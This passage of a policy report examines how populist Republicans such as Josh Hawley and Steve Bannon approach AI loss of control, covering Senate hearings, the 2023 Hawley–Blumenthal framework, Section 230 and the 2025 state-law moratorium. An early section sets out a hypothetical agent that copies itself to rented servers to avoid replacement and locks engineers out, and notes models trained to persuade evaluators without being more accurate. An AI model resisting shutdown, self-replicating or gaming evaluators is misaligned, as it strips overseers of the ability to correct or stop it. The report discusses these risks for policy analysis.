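# Populist Republicans and the risk of losing control of advanced AI

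## Who the populist Republicans are and what AI loss of control means

Populist Republicans side with workers, families and local communities against large companies and elites, and accept regulation to that end. Since 2023, some of them have been among the most vocal advocates in Washington for restraining frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. President Donald Trump has held nearly the opposite position since his first day back in office, which *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up as build faster, regulate less and beat China. In September 2026, Trump dismissed new safety warnings as talk of "things that won't happen", while Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating AI's "existential risk", the danger that the technology could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

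The Republican Party, which favors light regulation when it governs, thus contains some of the strongest advocates of government control over AI. Hawley and his allies may fear that AI systems could escape human control, or they may simply distrust the companies that build them and see AI as the newest product of Big Tech, a common political label for the largest American technology companies. Their motive affects which policies they would accept. Someone who fears the systems will want them tested before release even if the developer behaves impeccably, while someone angry at the companies may be satisfied once they pay for their own electricity and keep their chatbots away from children.

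### The politicians

Senator Josh Hawley is the central figure. In *Hawley warns Republicans*, Everett (2025) called him "perhaps the chamber's truest populist", in a party divided between its corporate-friendly establishment and its populist wing. Hawley described the same divide in June 2026, when he told a gala of American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of free-market orthodoxy, that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the worker and the family and the small town" (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

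Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, has been Hawley's partner on AI since 2023. Steve Bannon was Trump's White House chief strategist and now hosts *War Room*, a programme for the president's base. He warns that wealthy tech interests will impose a system he calls "technofeudalism" on ordinary Americans, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a House member from Georgia, voted for Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. In June she wrote that she would have voted no if she had known that it stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

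Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, fits the group least well. In technology policy she is best known for a children's online safety bill that she wrote with Blumenthal. She does not oppose AI as such, and in May 2026 she argued that Tennessee must lead in it for the sake of national security and American dominance, according to her Senate office's *Blackburn Keynotes Tennessee Valley Corridor National Summit in Chattanooga* (2026). She won the governorship in November and must resign from the Senate to take office, the Associated Press reported in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026).

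Trump and David Sacks are on the other side. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" and continued to advise the president after leaving that post. In a September 2026 interview that CBS News published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, led the Senate effort to hold back state AI laws. The American Conservative places him in a large middle group of pro-business Republicans rather than among the true believers, and describes him as one of those who seem to be genuinely trying to balance competing interests.

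The enthusiasts expect AI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and they think any hesitation could hand the lead to China. Some also distrust the alarm about AI. Basu reports that Trump's venture capitalist allies see it as a ploy by the dominant AI companies to lock in rules that suit them. Basu also reports that Sacks tells companies asking for a slowdown that they can slow themselves down. So suspicion of powerful AI firms leads some Republicans towards regulation and others away from it.

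Loss of control was not always prominent in this dispute. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, appeared on Bannon's programme to describe four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. One wanted faster development. The three against it worried about jobs, Chinese influence, and children drawn towards suicide by chatbots or endangered by deepfake pornography. Bannon called the fight "by far the most vicious" he had seen in Washington. Perrotta (2026) does not list loss of control among the worries in an account of the interview, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*.

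### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. In one hypothetical case, a company gives an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, the job of keeping a website online. Some months later the engineers decide to replace the agent, but it has already copied itself to rented computers elsewhere because shutting it down would interrupt the website. The copies keep changing the passwords the engineers need. A faulty agent that the engineers could reliably switch off would not meet this definition.

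Developers can produce such a system without meaning to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, calls a model "misaligned" when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and describes two ways this happens. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, although their answers were no more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

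The damage a misaligned system can do then depends on where people deploy it. An agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, and an error in a power grid does more harm than an error in a shop. As of February 2026, according to the report, current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and the likelihood and timing of a future risk were uncertain.

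Experts disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The international report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition to keep emergency planners focused on catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower threshold, referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

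Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, grade events by how many people they hurt and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They also reproduce the very broad definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", but also one that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A senator can therefore use "loss of control" in good faith for something that a safety researcher would call an ordinary malfunction.

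Most of what politicians say about AI concerns harms that occur while people still control it. In what specialists call misuse, a person directs a model to do harm, as when a criminal has it write malicious software. AI causes job losses when it works as its makers hoped. Censorship occurs when a company or government tunes a model to suppress certain opinions. Concentrated corporate power, which Bannon calls "technofeudalism," is close to the opposite of loss of control, because a few executives would control a great deal.

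Harm to children is harder to classify. Hawley's op-ed *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) gives two examples. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from them. A leaked document showed that Meta's guidelines had explicitly authorised "sensual" conversations between its AI and minors. If OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, never intended such replies, its chatbot was misaligned. But the company could still alter or withdraw the model, so this was at most a "deviation" on the scale of Stix and colleagues. On Hawley's account, people at Meta had written the permission down, so it was the company's decision, not a malfunction.

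### Federal preemption

Much of the Republican fight over AI has been about who may regulate it. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier AI developers to identify and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. If Congress preempted state AI laws, California could no longer enforce that requirement, even if Congress did not replace it with a federal one. Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that Senate Bill 53 would probably not qualify, because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies.

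Cruz argues that without preemption, a "50-state patchwork" of rules would drive AI development abroad and make the United States lose its race with China. LawAI agrees that concerns about state overregulation are legitimate and that frontier AI would ideally be regulated mainly at the federal level. But it objects to the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, because it would have removed a very broad class of state law without replacing it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out the proposal.

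A vote against preempting state AI laws is weak evidence that a senator fears any particular AI risk. Tuquero reports that most of the existing state laws PolitiFact sorted dealt with AI in health care, government, crime, employment, elections and the courts. A senator could want to keep all of these laws without worrying about losing control of AI.

### Effective altruism and the choice of messenger

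People who warn of loss of control are at a disadvantage in Republican Washington, more because of their associations than their arguments. Many of them come from effective altruism, a movement and donor network that grew out of Oxford philosophy around 2009 and tries to work out by careful reasoning how to do the most good. By 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Its most influential funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, add that many adherents work at the leading AI companies, and that 70 per cent of adherents in a 2024 survey leaned left.

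Trump's officials have made full use of it. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Nolan and Forlini describe such attacks as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The insult "doomer", for anyone who thinks that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity, serves the same purpose. Neither label is easy to apply to Hawley or Bannon, which makes the two men valuable to people who want Congress to act on AI risk. It is a reasonable guess that a Republican senator will listen to Bannon sooner than to a researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant.

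Conservative credentials do not guarantee access to the White House, either. The group Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who says that nobody in the group has "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". Political spending has not won many Republican allies so far. Anthropic, an AI company that favours binding safety rules, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network that backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the network's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. However, Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the Republican losses may have had little to do with AI.

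### Three questions for each speech, bill and vote

Words like "control" and "safety" do not settle what a politician fears, because people use them for every harm described above. Three questions get further:

1. Which harm does the politician name?
2. Does the remedy act on what the system can do, or on how the company behaves?
3. Would the objection stand if the developer were small, well liked or public?

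The harm a politician names is the easiest of these to find but the least reliable guide, since politicians pick examples that move an audience. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) presents Hawley as betting that children's safety, jobs and rising costs can turn his party against Big Tech. It also quotes him saying that conversations with parents convinced him "to my core", and he could be both strategic and sincere.

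Remedies are more informative because they commit a politician to something. Pre-deployment approval, which bars companies from releasing a model until the government has tested and cleared it, regulates the AI system itself, while a duty to disclose layoffs caused by AI, which Hawley has also proposed, regulates the company's conduct. Liability, the legal responsibility to pay or be punished for harm a product causes, applies to the company but can also affect the system, since a company that faces ruinous damages may build a safer model.

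A model that resists shutdown is as dangerous in a university or government laboratory as it is at Google. Using the developer as a test needs some care, because frontier models are so expensive that large firms build almost all of them. A bill that exempts small developers may reflect hostility to big companies, or only the fact that small developers do not build the most capable systems.

Suppose a senator says, "Nobody, the Pentagon included, should switch on a model until independent testers have shown that we can switch it off." This senator fears loss of control, because the harm is a system that people cannot stop and the remedy depends on what the system does under test. The mention of the Pentagon shows that the concern applies whoever owns the system. Now suppose a colleague says, "Four companies in California should not decide what Americans read and whether they have work. Break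 them up." This colleague objects to the industry, because the harms are censorship, job losses and corporate power. The remedy would leave every existing model as capable as before, and much of the objection would disappear if forty small companies owned the same technology.

The two views are compatible. Someone who thinks the models are dangerous has reason to care who owns them, and a voter who already resents Big Tech may find it easier to believe that its products are unsafe.

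Applying these questions to Hawley's op-ed shows that it is about how people use AI, although its title suggests a warning about loss of control. He calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and discusses jobs, data centres and children. He wants companies to supply their own power, and he wants criminal penalties for those whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The penalties would make as much sense against a small firm as against a giant, so his position is more than dislike of Big Tech. Drawing on C. S. Lewis, he writes that the "final stake" is "the conquest of some men by other men", a danger in which human beings are still in control.

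Joe Allen, a writer long associated with *War Room*, gave the reverse case to a hard-right audience in Dallas in September 2026, using the language of border politics to describe a loss of control. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that he called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies".

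## 2023 to early 2025: how Hawley and Bannon came to AI

Hawley came to AI after years of fighting the large technology companies, and Bannon through a religious critique that Joe Allen developed as an editor at *War Room*. Before May 2025, the two men had little in common on AI beyond a dislike of the people building it. Hawley hardly raised the fear of losing control of AI, and for Allen it was one concern among several.

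### Hawley and Big Tech

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hawley had already attacked Big Tech on most of the grounds he would later use against AI. As Missouri's attorney general, he opened an antitrust investigation of Google in 2017. As a senator, he proposed banning addictive features such as endless scrolling in 2019, and his 2021 book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* argued for breaking up the largest firms. In early 2023 he proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media.

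He also wanted to weaken Section 230, a 1996 provision of US communications law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Hawley objected that the companies were protected while they silenced conservatives, and in 2019 he introduced a bill to withdraw the protection from large platforms that could not prove they were politically neutral. He repeated the complaint in December 2023, telling the Senate that the companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like", as his office reported in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

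Hawley saw AI as the next product of the same technology firms. At a hearing in July 2023, he named Google, Microsoft and Meta, then said, "It's all the same people" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, official transcript, 2024).

### Sam Altman's hearing, May 2023

Hawley's formal work on AI began in the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where Blumenthal was chairman and Hawley the senior Republican. On 16 May 2023 they questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Before the hearing, Hawley said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that AI had implications for "elections, jobs, and security".

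Hawley opened by asking whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb. He then asked how Americans could use AI for their own liberty and "not for the power of the few", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The second question suggests that his comparison to the bomb reflected a concern about concentrated power rather than human survival.

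Hawley's questions were about manipulation. He had read a paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who found that a language model trained on a group's usual news sources could predict how that group would answer opinion surveys. He asked whether companies, campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. He then imagined a model trained on the personal data that Google and Meta collect, "supercharging that war for attention". In both cases the AI does what its owner wants. Marcus suggested something worse, that the systems might manipulate people directly, perhaps without anyone intending it, but Hawley did not pursue the idea.

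Near the end of the hearing, Hawley read out the dangers he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He then asked, "Did I miss anything?" He had limited the list to AI "even in its current form", which may explain why loss of control was not on it. But the subject had come up that morning. Altman had told another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, that a licensing agency should test whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Blumenthal had quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

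Hawley did show interest in one proposal from people worried about advanced AI. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. He asked each witness about it. When Montgomery said she would rather prioritise ethics and responsible technology than pause development, he asked whether a pause would not help develop safety standards. Blumenthal, his Democratic partner, opposed a pause because he expected America's adversaries to carry on. Hawley never endorsed the letter, but he was more open to it than Blumenthal was.

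Hawley was more sceptical about a new regulatory agency, which Altman and Marcus both favoured. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He wanted a federal right of action, a law letting anyone harmed by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) sue the company. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, such as mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

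Liability works less well against loss of control than against the harms on Hawley's list. A court can compensate someone whom a chatbot has defamed, but liability could help with an irreversible disaster only by deterring companies beforehand. But a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear larger damages.

### The scientists' hearing, July 2023

Loss of control was much more prominent at the 25 July hearing. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, surprised by how much of the discussion concerned existential risk, posted *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*.

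Russell said that he had spent most of the past decade on a single problem: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He compared the difficulty to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. He was describing misalignment caused by a badly specified objective, and gave social media as an example. Companies trained their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users and polarising societies. Language models worried him more, because they learn by imitating people and nobody knows what objectives they pick up. He wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

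Bengio estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a "rogue AI" perhaps a hundredfold, but not to zero, so he also wanted research into defences. Amodei concentrated on the danger that AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. He expected the risks from truly autonomous models to come later, but perhaps not much later.

Blumenthal, who in May had called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare, took all this up. He spoke of an AI that resists being turned off, or that decides by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked the witnesses whether the law should require a way to shut systems down.

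Hawley heard the same testimony and named four priorities: workers, children, consumers and national security. His "true nightmare" was a world in which AI belonged to the American government, foreign powers and "one or two or three corporations" that acted as governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. He asked what would happen to the supply of AI chips if China invaded Taiwan. He put into the record a newspaper report that workers in Kenya had earned an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for work on ChatGPT that exposed them to descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Later he asked whether companies should pay Americans for using their personal data.

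Russell and Hawley therefore meant different things by "control". Russell was asking whether people could control the machine, while Hawley was in effect asking which people controlled the technology.

His best exchange with Amodei shows why the second question matters even to someone who cares mostly about the first. Amodei explained that Anthropic trained its model, Claude, to follow a written set of principles, including one against producing misinformation. "Do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" Hawley asked. He argued that what counts as ethical depends on who owns the system, and that Google might think it perfectly ethical to hold people's attention by any means. A fully obedient AI would solve Russell's problem, but its owner could still use it in the ways Hawley feared.

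The senators' offices described the hearing just as differently. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. The headline quotation in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Blumenthal's office, was a warning to beware of what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it".

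### The framework of September 2023

About six weeks later, on 8 September, the two senators announced a joint one-page plan for AI legislation, in five parts. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

1. **Licensing and an oversight body.** Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent body. To get a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would guard against the capture that Hawley had warned of in May.
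2. **Liability.** Both the oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230 did not cover AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated images of child abuse.
3. **Export limits.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.
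4. **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI, and a public database would record serious incidents.
5. **Consumers and children.** People would gain control over the use of their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

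Licensing is the part most relevant to loss of control, because it concerns what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers would run the tests, and the oversight body would check that they had a testing programme. This was milder than pre-deployment approval, because the text did not require the government to clear each model before release. The senators also did not say what the tests should look for, although Altman and Amodei had both told them that models should be tested for self-replication.

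At the July hearing, Blumenthal used "safety brakes", a term he credited to Microsoft, to mean a way to terminate an AI system that was spreading out of control. The framework also called for safety brakes, but the examples it gave were notifying people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a right to have a human review it. These measures would help someone whom a bank's software had refused a loan, but would not stop a runaway system.

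Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the plan, so its licensing body, disclosure rules, and protections for consumers and children remained proposals. The Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips in October 2023, but it used powers it already had. Hawley returned to several of the plan's ideas in separate bills from July 2025.

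### The Section 230 bill

Liability got further than the rest because Hawley and Blumenthal had already written a bill covering part of it, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which they introduced on 14 June 2023. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave deepfakes as its example of the harm. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, the bill would have removed Section 230 immunity wherever the conduct at issue involved "the use or provision" of generative AI.

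The case for the bill rests on a distinction Marcus drew in May between reproducing content, as Facebook does when a user posts a slander, and generating it, as a chatbot does. It was unclear whether Section 230 covered chatbots. Hawley had told Altman that it did not, and Marcus replied that nobody knew. The bill would have settled the question by taking this possible defence away from the companies. That was narrower than the broad right to sue Hawley had proposed in May, because a victim would still have needed another law to sue under.

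The bill drew opposition from left and right. The American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity signed a letter warning that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, credited Section 230 with enabling enormous growth in online speech and commerce. Its commentary, *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, warned that the bill could stop the next digital revolution "before it starts". The critics had a point about the bill's breadth, because "use" of generative AI could cover both the company that built an AI translator and a small website that runs its visitors' comments through it.

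On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. The two Republicans later fought over state AI laws as well.

Hawley kept making the argument in early 2024, with more emphasis on families. In remarks that his office published as *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*, he said parents should "have their day in court" like the customers of any other company. But at another hearing, on the use of people's work and images, he pointed to a weakness in his own remedy. *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, also from his office, quotes him on what someone can do about a faked picture: "Go file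 a legal suit?" He said most people do not have the money to sue.

### Joe Allen, Steve Bannon and transhumanism

Ten days before Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework, Bannon's War Room Books published Joe Allen's *Dark Aeon* (2023), an attack on transhumanism, the project of merging people with machines. Bannon wrote the foreword. Before becoming *War Room*'s transhumanism editor, Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution in relation to religion at Boston University and worked as a rigger on concert tours, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*.

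Allen defines transhumanism so broadly that people can take part in it without having heard the word. In his account, "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones, and will proceed to wiring human brains to AI systems.

The religious objection is that the people building AI are trying to take God's place. Allen describes a rising "techno-religion", and Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon* reports that he compares the wish to overcome human limits with Lucifer's pursuit of godlike status. In June 2025, when Bannon was already campaigning against the moratorium, Salon quoted him as saying that the most irresponsible people were building AI for "their own efforts for eternal life", as well as for money and power. He had also called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. Allen told Salon that Bannon probably meant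 this much more literally than Allen himself would.

A related humanist objection does not depend on religious belief. It is the fear that people who rely on machines to think, remember and choose for them will end up adapting their lives to the machines. When Jonathan Pageau (2025) interviewed Allen for *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he introduced their subject by asking what happens when tools "stop serving us and begin to define us". They also discussed "the myth of the disembodied mind", the idea that a person is essentially information that could exist without a body.

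Allen and Russell both think that decent people can build something terrible. Allen writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination", and Russell's example is King Midas, who meant no harm. Both also doubt that humans will stay in charge of what they are making. Shortform's summary lists runaway AI among the subjects of Allen's book, so Allen was writing about loss of control, in some form, by 2023.

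But only Russell's objection could be resolved by better engineering. It depends on misalignment, which is a technical fault, and he told the senators that he hoped for AI that was "provably safe and beneficial". He estimated the potential value of general-purpose AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Allen objected that merging a human being with a machine is blasphemous, and a brain implant that obeyed its wearer perfectly would still do that. It would also spread faster than a faulty one.

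Another weakness of Bannon's version as an argument about AI systems is that much of it concerns the character of their makers. Even a devout Christian could train a model that resists shutdown. Salon also notes that Bannon was struggling with Elon Musk for influence on the right, and that AI may have been part of that struggle. His religious objection could still be sincere, but the rivalry gives him a reason to press it hardest against Musk.

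### The three questions before May 2025

In these years Hawley warned of lost jobs, manipulation, exploited workers, injured children and, above all, concentrated power. His preferred remedy was to let people sue the companies. The main exception was the licensing plan, which would have required testing of the most capable models. Blumenthal's influence on it is easy to see, because Hawley had been doubtful about agencies in May and Blumenthal had called for licences in July. Still, Hawley put his name to the plan when few Republicans were proposing anything similar.

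Some of Hawley's objections would have applied even if the developers had been small or publicly owned. His Section 230 bill covered generative AI regardless of who provided it, and a deepfake from a two-person firm does the same damage as one from Google. Public ownership would not have satisfied him either, because he counted the federal government among the powers in his nightmare. But that nightmare was about a few owners holding too much power over everyone else. Spreading the same models among a thousand firms would have eased that fear, though it would also have made a kill switch harder to enforce.

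Allen and Bannon were almost the opposite of Hawley. They named a harm to humanity itself, and Allen would object to a brain implant whether the company selling it was large, small or state-run. In that respect he was closer to Russell than Hawley was. But he and Bannon offered no remedy specific enough to judge. *Dark Aeon* appeared with a promise that humanity could still save itself if people refused to look away, which was too vague to write into a bill.

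## May to July 2025: the moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Hawley and Bannon both opposed it. Over the next seven weeks, Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition on federal grants, offered to halve its length, and finally joined the Democrats in removing it.

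### What the House passed

At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Cruz asked witnesses whether they would support a moratorium. He later said he would put a ten-year one in a bill of his own, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two defenders of the proposal. The House moved faster, and its Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the measure on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove it before the final vote, but the Rules Committee defeated her attempt. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending had drawn far more attention than the AI clause, according to IAPP, and Greene later said she had not known it was there.

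The House text barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by PolitiFact. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced or replaced a human decision. That definition reached well beyond chatbots and could cover a formula for setting rents or a program that ranks job applicants.

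The moratorium let states keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits for it. States could keep requirements that federal law also imposed, or that applied equally to AI and to other systems doing a comparable job, and they could charge reasonable fees if these applied equally too. Shortly before the vote, House Republicans exempted laws with criminal penalties as well. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that this would protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

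Under these rules, a state could still have enforced a general ban on lending discrimination when a bank used AI, but not a rule requiring only banks that used AI to assess their systems for discrimination. The rules would also have blocked a requirement to test frontier models for self-replication, since ordinary software has no equivalent requirement. The state could probably have enforced it only by making violations a crime.

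### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium argued that the United States needed a single AI market and that state laws were about to divide it into fifty. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in state legislatures. They cited New York's proposed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and a similar bill in Illinois, each of which would have imposed its own reporting rules and regular outside audits. They argued that a large company could absorb the cost of complying, but that it would add up quickly for a small laboratory.

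Congress had pre-empted the states before without putting new federal rules in place. It stopped them from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, and from imposing special taxes on internet access in 1998. Frazier and Thierer credited this kind of restraint for the success of the American internet industry. They also argued that a moratorium would not leave people unprotected, because the law on fraud, defective products and civil rights would still apply to AI.

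Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had served on the House's bipartisan AI task force, rejected the charge that the measure was a gift to Big Tech and said it would help small companies succeed. He also thought state legislatures were obstructing Congress, because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted a federal privacy law the year before. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

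Supporters saw the provision as urgent because of competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "deep blue states" might smother AI with regulation and weaken the country against its enemies. He added that the president supported the provision as then written (Caldwell, 2025, *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*). White House advisers Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it. It was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

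The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements issued by Cruz's staff, also includes manufacturers, retailers, the anti-tax Club for Growth and a lobby for start-ups. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, favoured a moratorium too. Cruz did not oppose every AI law. That spring he had steered a bill through Congress that made it a federal crime to share intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent.

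Uniformity is a good argument for a national AI law, but the moratorium did not contain such a law. Its supporters relied on general laws to fill the gap, but those mostly apply after the harm is done, so they are a poor substitute for testing and reporting duties. Pausing state laws for ten years and relying on Congress to act in the meantime was also a large risk, given that ChatGPT was only two and a half years old.

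### How a ban became a condition on grants

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Republicans had 53 seats, so they used reconciliation, a procedure that passes budget measures by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of reconciliation bills, and the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on whether a provision complies. If she had ruled against the moratorium, its supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it, including at least seven from Democrats.

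The House text looked vulnerable under the Byrd rule, which excludes a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The text attached the ban to $500 million for modernising federal computer systems, but states would have had to obey the ban whether or not the money had anything to do with them. State legislators argued that the ban's purpose was plainly to limit the states. Supporters could only answer that the ban was part of a larger spending programme, and that a single national market would raise economic growth and therefore tax revenue.

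Cruz solved the problem by offering the $500 million to states for AI infrastructure instead, on condition that they paused their AI regulations. His committee published this version on 5 June. Because the pause was now a condition of a grant, it was much easier to defend as a budget measure. The money would pass through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress had created in 2021 with more than $42 billion to extend high-speed internet access. Hawley's office confirmed almost at once that he was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the new version, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

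Senators then argued for three weeks about which money was at stake. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories that took part in BEAD, the new $500 million would have come to about $9 million each, which a state that valued its AI laws could refuse. The older fund would have come to more than $750 million each, which few governors could have turned down.

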